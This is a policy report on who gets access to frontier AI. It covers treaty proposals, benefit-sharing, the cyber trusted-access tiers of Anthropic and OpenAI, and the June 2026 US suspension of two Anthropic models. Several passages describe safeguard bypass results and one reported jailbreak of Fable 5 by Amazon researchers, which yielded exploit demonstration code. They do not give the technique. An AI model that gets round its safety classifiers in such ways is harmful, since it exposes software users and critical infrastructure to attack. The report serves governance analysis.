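The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, offers the strictest terms. It believes AI far more capable than people at every mental task would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building such AI, possibly for decades, while preserving access to existing AI they consider safe.

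Under the draft, countries would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the rules would have forbidden it. The draft would allow for exemptions for safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

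Members could keep using AI chips to run existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Chip sales between members would have a "presumption of approval", meaning a technical body would normally let them proceed, while sales to non-members would have a presumption of denial.

Sales of chipmaking machines would be controlled more strictly, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Selling these machines even to a member would require consensus on an executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore stop a third from becoming a chip supplier.

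Non-members might keep some access to AI. They could still rent chips in member countries over the internet, because monitoring there would reveal prohibited training. Scher and colleagues add that members could end these rentals if necessary, and also stop non-members from using hosted models. A non-member might therefore keep its access for years and then lose it through a decision it had no part in.

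If inspectors could no longer confirm that a member's chips weren't being used for prohibited work, the chips would have to stay off until inspectors could confirm it again. The treaty provides for settling disputes before members take protective action against each other. If a country was clearly trying to build superintelligence, members could use diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project by other means. Countries that never joined would face the same threat.

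The presumption of approval gives recipients unusually clear protection against refusal, but only for a technology that the treaty would largely freeze. A hospital could keep the models it has but might wait decades for much better ones. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful capabilities, but argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the loss. Anyone who thinks the danger is much smaller will think the treaty gives up too much. They also acknowledge that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign it.

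| Proposal | What a compliant state gets | What it must do | What happens if it breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Subsidised models, computing capacity, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI and keep high-risk systems from non-members | Expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Permission to import the most advanced chips in quantity | Meet an international agency's standards and accept monitoring | No more imports until it complies |
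| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Access to members' markets and eligibility for their AI exports | Adopt the standards in law and enforce them | Loss of markets and possibly of chips and models |
| Superintelligence treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Presumed approval of chip purchases and use of existing models | Limit training and research, and accept monitoring of chips | Chips switched off, sanctions, and disruption of prohibited projects |

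Of the four plans, only Chips for Peace clearly obliges some countries to pay for others' access, and it doesn't specify how much. The other three mostly remove obstacles for states that behave well, which helps a country that already has money and a willing seller.

### What should suppliers share?

The proposals mix very different benefits. Dennis and colleagues sort the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money made from AI.

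Resources include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Sharing these does the most to make a country independent. With them, local developers could build models for languages that the leading models handle badly, or for places with unreliable internet. But each resource is of little use without the others. A data centre needs engineers, and engineers often leave. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Sharing resources is also risky, because people who can build a useful model may be able to build a harmful one.

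Computing power is easier to share cautiously than data or knowledge. Several states could pay for a common pool, as European countries did for the particle physics laboratory CERN, and let researchers use it remotely. The pool's managers could reduce or end a user's allowance, but nobody can withdraw knowledge of a training method once it has been shared.

Recipients of finished AI systems don't have to pay to develop their own. Governments could subsidise these systems for foreign users, as donors subsidise vaccines through the international organisation Gavi. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, and Netflix and Microsoft already vary their prices by country. Dennis and colleagues doubt that AI developers will cut prices much, since some were reportedly losing money in early 2025. Customers in rich countries could also disguise their location to get the lower price.

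AI companies could pay recipients a share of the money directly, or a public body could collect and distribute it. Recipients could spend it on whatever they needed most, including things unrelated to AI. Companies and their shareholders would probably resist, and there are few precedents for redistributing a single industry's profits on this scale. For security officials, though, cash has an advantage over access to AI because it doesn't itself provide dangerous capabilities or need a classifier to screen for misuse.

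Cash is the weakest guarantee of access to AI because it doesn't oblige anyone to sell. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations in April 2026, a rich foreign bank outside that group couldn't get access by paying more. Nor would a foreign water utility be able to, even with a generous grant from an AI fund.

All three approaches need electricity and internet connections, but only 37 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues recommend that governments and aid organisations start immediately on low-risk digital infrastructure and AI applications for development while states negotiate the harder questions. This seems right, and it would help many people who have no use for a frontier model, but it would do little for a government that wants the strongest models to defend its networks.

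### What governments have promised

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on access to AI by consensus, both limited to non-military uses. The March resolution, led by the United States, calls on states to help developing countries gain fair access to the benefits of safe AI. The July resolution, led by China, covers the training, infrastructure and cooperation that countries need to use AI themselves. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase China can quote against American export controls. Neither resolution creates a duty to supply AI, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

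In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which is not a treaty. In it, they promised partnerships to widen access to open models, training data and computing power. They also asked the UN Secretary-General to propose ways to fund capacity-building through voluntary contributions.

The compact also led to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues had suggested as a possible place to negotiate benefit-sharing. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue is for discussing cooperation and exchanging experience. It cannot order a state or company to supply AI, though states could use it to prepare an agreement that would require them to.

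The international AI summits have produced more specific funding proposals. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the 2025 Paris summit, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, participating governments took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which aims to widen access to basic AI resources but is non-binding. At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries.

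The United States has treated access mainly as a matter of exports and aid. Its Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, approved nearly $8 million in financing for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. For comparison, the computing used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million. In 2024, the State Department's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for capacity-building and wider access in developing countries.

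In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Under the programme, groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries or regions. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The companies must still obey US export controls, and the order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A foreign government may therefore get cheap finance and a willing seller, but it couldn't use the programme to challenge a refused export licence.

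China makes the broader promises. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits as a fundamental principle, and Dennis and colleagues report that it commits China to support AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries and to provide AI products and services. In July 2025, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. These policy statements give no foreign government a legal claim to Chinese chips or models.

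Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models. This gives foreign users something more dependable than these promises, because Beijing can't take the weights back. Foreign governments still need chips to run the models, and they have no assurance that the developers will publish the weights of their next models.

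## How do AI companies decide who may use restricted capabilities?

Companies currently make most of the decisions about who gets the strongest AI models, whatever governments promise. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built up a trusted-access programme for computer security. Both publish many of their terms, but neither guarantees access. OpenAI tells applicants that no contract or purchase can guarantee them a place.

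### From invitations to applications

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026, gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven were nine technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. The announcement did not name the 40 or more other organisations that got access.

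In June Anthropic upgraded these partners to Claude Mythos 5 and released a more restricted version, Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 passed requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user, in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company merged the two schemes on 6 October. Glasswing members moved into the top tier.

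OpenAI earlier relied on applications. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove they were cybersecurity defenders. In August it sorted approved users into two tiers of Daybreak, its range of security products.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant for |
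|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfers |
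| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, such as reviewing code and checking repairs |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and research on flaws |

Both companies also keep access to each domain separate. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay fully in place for users approved for security work. In June, the company announced that a small number of researchers would get the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cyber safeguards still on. It was cautious because Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models in a test of predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

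### How much a tier unlocks

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier gives users little more access to advanced cyber capabilities than ordinary users have. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of how often the company's models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for Daybreak Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent.

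Blue makes so little difference on this test because approval removes only the outer filters that screen requests. The model itself was also trained to refuse, and only a differently trained model will comply. Removing the filters may help much more with everyday defensive work, which the test did not cover.

Anthropic ran a comparable test on Claude Opus 5.5, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), with five attempts at each of ten challenges that required a multi-stage attack. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model succeeded 34 times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this is effectively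 the model's success rate with no safeguards. Red Team users are still blocked from work on ransomware and from testing high-risk safety systems, but for much other offensive work Anthropic is relying on having chosen the right organisations.

OpenAI has been more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's release after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. By late November, Astra kept its standard safeguards for Blue users unless their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval for everyone, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber required both Red and a further approval. Individuals ordinarily can't apply for Red, so even an independent researcher with an excellent record could not get a less restricted Astra.

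This also shows how a user can keep the same approval but get less from it as new models come out. In August, Blue approval loosened the safeguards on one of OpenAI's frontier models, but three months later it did not, by itself, loosen them on the newest models.

### Getting approved

Glasswing had selection criteria but no open application. The roughly 150 organisations added on 2 June had to meet the security requirements of Anthropic, which estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it favours large software vendors over a single town's waterworks.

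Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current programme's requirements. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, holds these records, and Anthropic sets the rules for their use. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work.

Organisations must also sign a statement attesting that they protect their accounts. Defense Access requires them to use logins with more than one proof of identity and to replace API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires devices that the organisation controls and background checks on staff. Unless somebody inspects these controls, the attestation is reliable only if the applicant is honest.

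Anthropic asks for stronger evidence from people who want to write exploits. A company's own testing team needs proof of a security programme, such as a current certificate, and someone with authority over the systems must approve each test in advance. A security firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a redacted example of recent work.

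Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed its Red Team responses. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each applicant together with the US government.

The water utility from the earlier example would probably get Defense Access fairly easily, since Anthropic considers that tier suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. If its engineers wanted to test their own pump controllers by attacking them, they might need Specialized Access. In that case, if the utility were foreign, US officials would help judge its application. Anthropic doesn't explain what those officials look for or whether they can veto an applicant, and this is probably the most important undisclosed term in either programme.

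OpenAI publishes less about the evidence it wants. It considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion gives it wide discretion to choose between honest applicants. Since September, it has also required individual users to log in with a physical security key.

Identity checks also produce errors. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher complained that Persona had confirmed their identity but OpenAI's programme rejected them. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. OpenAI's support staff reportedly had no way to escalate the case. One complaint can't show how common such errors are, and neither company's programme guide gives the number of rejected applicants.

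### Terms of use

Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that take a service offline. OpenAI has similar rules, and its additional terms for government users exclude all offensive operations. A state that used its defensive access to attack a neighbour would therefore breach its terms of access, even if its own law allowed the attack.

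The companies also keep records. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced a rule to store all traffic for 30 days, log each time a person looked at it, and delete it afterwards in almost all cases. It promised not to train new models on the data. The verification programme also requires retention, with exemptions for some organisations. Amazon's Bedrock service cannot yet support human review of automated warnings, so most of its customers have to wait, whatever their credentials. OpenAI's approval does not include an exemption from storage.

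Other terms are meant to stop approved users from passing their access to others. Anthropic's approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems, and a company that serves clients needs separate permission. If the company's staff use the model on a client's behalf, the client may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products that would let a customer prompt the less restricted model directly. An outside testing firm must apply in its own name, so the water utility could not lend its login to a contractor.

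OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* likewise forbids customers from sharing credentials or selling access without written consent. Customers must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. They are responsible for everything done with their approved credentials, and must cover OpenAI's costs if a breach leads to claims by third parties. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. An honest utility could therefore lose a lot of money if one of its engineers misused the access, so it has a good reason to monitor its staff.

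Anthropic has started to supply results, rather than direct access, to customers who would not pass the checks or don't want to go through them. Since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5 to scan their code, list flaws and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. A user who receives only a repair has much less opportunity to steer it. The list of flaws is still sensitive, since it would help an attacker until everyone had installed the repairs.

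### Losing access

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI reserves a broader right to take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business, including suspension without a refund, even if it has found no violation. A government can also interrupt access for everyone, as the US order of June 2026 did.

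Anthropic lets a rejected applicant reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and keep any lower tier it already has. The company mentions appeals for identity checks but describes none for an organisation that loses its tier. Neither company's programme terms offer an independent hearing. These terms give little protection against sudden withdrawal to a hospital or bank that has built its defences around a model.

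Some cut-offs are automatic. If an organisation on Anthropic's API platform exceeds its number of approved users in either of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. This rule is at least predictable, and the organisation can fix the problem itself.

### Who got in, and when

All eleven outside launch partners were American. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview early on, and Anthropic reported in May that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier security model, to the British institute and its US counterpart, according to SecurityBrief UK. Both bodies received access as testers, a different role from defending a country's networks.

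The June expansion of Glasswing reached organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Japanese banks reportedly gained access in 2026, after a ministerial meeting. EU bodies tried to get access in May but failed. The EU produced an action plan on cybersecurity and AI in July, but European institutions still had to persuade the supplier to give them access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access in September.

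If the account of the Japanese banks is right, a minister's attention may have helped them more than an application would have. This isn't necessarily favouritism, because a government can vouch for a bank, and its involvement may reassure a supplier that someone will investigate misuse. But a bank in a country whose ministers lack such connections is just as exposed to attack.

### Who should get a head start?

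Critics object that private companies are rationing security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure and now also depends on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among the first to get Mythos. Competitors outside that first group had to do without it, as did their customers.

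Nationality also matters. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A company with that aim will not treat all foreign defenders alike, however good their security is. There is good reason to be cautious about hostile states, but restricting access also affects those countries' hospitals and water systems.

Anthropic replies that limiting access to a small group gives defenders time. In June it expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without adequate safeguards. It hoped that giving the makers of widely used software access first would get the worst flaws repaired before then. People outside the group would benefit too, because a repair to a web browser protects everyone who installs the update, including people in countries where Anthropic would never grant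 access.

This argument is strong for shared software but much weaker for software that only one organisation uses, such as a bank's internal payment system or the control programs at a waterworks. Nobody else will repair that software, so its owner needs either access to the model or help from someone who has it. This helps explain why foreign banks and security agencies wanted access rather than waiting for updates.

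Anthropic doesn't defend the small group as permanent. It has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. It also suggested in April that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually be best suited to run large security projects of this kind. If that body helped decide who got access, it could also address some of the complaints about private gatekeepers.

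### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The case for a head start depends on whether flaws get fixed, and the record on fixes is mixed. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

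Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, fared worse. Anthropic's scans found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Anthropic's public dashboard, as relayed by Openwall (2026), showed 1,596 reports and 97 known repairs for flaws of every severity.

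Some delay was to be expected after so short a time, and Anthropic probably missed some repairs that maintainers made quietly. But several maintainers said they were overstretched, and some asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but the Firefox result and the British tests suggest that he went too far there. He is right that outsiders can't check most of the numbers, although publishing an unrepaired flaw would endanger people who use the software.

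The later figures are larger but no easier to interpret. In October, Anthropic announced that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and its own open-source scans had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total were high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, about one for every 14 flaws, though one patch may repair several flaws.

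The partner figures come from only 33 reports, and the partners did not all classify their findings the same way. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher, but partners with impressive results may have been more willing to report them. If so, scaling up their numbers would exaggerate the total.

Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public record, or 0.8 percent of the total. That implies a total of about 26,000, which apparently includes thousands of suspected flaws that nobody had yet confirmed or reported. Of the roughly 2,300 that maintainers had fixed or been told about, about 9 percent had been fixed. That is still low, and five months is longer than the 90 days the industry customarily allows before disclosure.

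Companies repair their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Many organisations may therefore benefit more from engineers with time to make repairs than from admission to the top tier. Anthropic seems to agree, since in August it set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

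There is much less evidence on misuse. There appears to be no public count of vetted users whom either company has caught misusing a model, and the lack of reported cases could mean that the checks work or that misuse has gone unnoticed. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. If true, this would be a case of diversion, which even perfect screening of the invited organisations might not have prevented.

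## What did the US suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 show?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's access terms for its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order concerned only foreigners, but it cut off every customer, including Americans. The controls lasted 18 days.

### From release to recall and back

Anthropic and the US government were already on bad terms. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government then put the company on a national security blacklist. Anthropic was fighting the listing in court. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that June that the government should be able to block a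 frontier model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards.

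At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and had no end date. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an account by the law firm HSF Kramer.

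Americans were still formally allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that such checks are hard because people open accounts with little more than an email address, nobody asks for their citizenship, and cheap software can disguise where they are. Blocking foreign locations would also have missed a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

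That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as a *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). On 23 June a customer, the US firm Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order.

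Anthropic's engineers were meanwhile meeting officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained banned.

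On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US organisations. Anthropic announced that it was coordinating with the government to restore access for the other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, including foreign members. Foreign defenders were therefore still waiting for the US government after the licence requirement had ended.

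### How a letter to one company became a worldwide ban

US export controls usually work through published rules, but an "is informed" letter is faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses the letter to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for exports that previously didn't need one. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never used one this broadly.

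The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, the law treats that as an export to Brazil. Lutnick applied the same reasoning to foreigners who prompt a model from within the country.

He cited two legal provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". The June letter fits that description well. However, the power covers only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period, according to the text on FindLaw.

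The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that process. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). This does not explain how Commerce had identified the two models as an emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

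The second provision is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It concerns the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries. BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that these services will get the item, and it then reviews applications with a presumption of denial. On the face of the rule, the same presumption would have applied to a German hospital seeking a licence to use Fable 5 as to Russian military intelligence.

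The first objection in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is that Commerce took a rule about military intelligence in named countries and applied it to everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The rule defines such a use narrowly, as work on military equipment that supports an intelligence arm of the armed forces, and most customers who lost access were not involved in such work.

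The government could answer that Anthropic already refused service to China, Russia and several of the other countries, so a ban limited to them would have changed little. An intelligence officer who wanted the model would pose as a citizen of another country, such as Portugal, and Anthropic admitted that it could not check. This is a real problem, but it undermines the order too, because the officer could just as easily have posed as an American. R Street adds that the directive did not stop an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers.

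### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

The larger legal question is whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives any technology, since the weights never leave the developer. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can, with much effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

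Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Software companies built their businesses on that advice, which was still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law already covered it.

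Two arguments favour Commerce. The first concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. If a competitor can rebuild part of a model this way, access to the answers begins to look like access to the technology.

The other argument treats individual answers as the export. US rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a working piece of attack code might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks such code arguably does, and that the legal framework for the order is at least plausible. But this argument would only justify blocking dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's model safeguards could not block those answers, which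 the two sides disputed.

Legion also argued that the answers are "informational materials", which Congress has barred the president from blocking under his emergency economic powers, to protect the free flow of information. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this limit as applying to sanctions but not to export rules. Yet section 4817 itself forbids controls on any technology described in the clause that sets this limit, so Legion's argument may be stronger than the essay suggests.

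Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Commerce's legal theory therefore remains untested in court.

### What the bypass produced

Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is the most detailed available. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic concludes that the bypass allowed only routine defensive work that its classifiers had blocked as a precaution.

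These results come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in them, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a replication. The company is also the only source for the claim that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered Anthropic's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) offers a little outside support, mentioning a security researcher who had seen the underlying work and denied that it was a jailbreak.

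The government's version is far more alarming and less detailed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export order was a reluctant last resort. An official likewise told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

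Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence and complained that the letter lacked specific details of the security concern. Reuters found that the letter did give a reason, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but this is the legal finding the regulation requires, and Lutnick stated it without the supporting facts.

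Both accounts of the conversation could be true, since officials may have asked for a pause by phone and Anthropic's engineers may have thought what they heard did not justify one. Kessler later denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and told Congress it followed the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global's report of the hearing includes no findings from that evaluation.

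A separate worry about China might explain more of the suspension than the bypass does. Semafor reported that US officials thought Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer cites another report, from a single source, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. If officials did have this worry, it would explain why they cited military intelligence and included Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was not the model Amazon had bypassed. It would also have called for a different remedy, since Anthropic could have removed one partner without switching off a product it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

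### The case for acting first

Hoefer gives the best argument for the government: nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. A mistaken suspension wastes time and money but can be reversed within weeks, whereas no later order will undo the damage if attackers use a model to write exploits or a rival copies its abilities. Officials who hear on a Friday that a public model's safeguards have failed may reasonably suspend it first and investigate afterwards. Even Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that the public record gave Commerce a factual basis for its fear of foreign military intelligence services.

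This argument is weaker because a suspension harms others besides the supplier. For two weeks, defenders could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws, while attackers with other tools carried on.

The two sides were also measuring different things. Hoefer distinguishes a test of incremental risk, which measures what a model adds to the tools an adversary already has, from a test of capability, which a model fails if it has a dangerous ability at all. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, Fable 5 passes the first test, but the comparison is irrelevant to the second. Hoefer points out that the capability test is much easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

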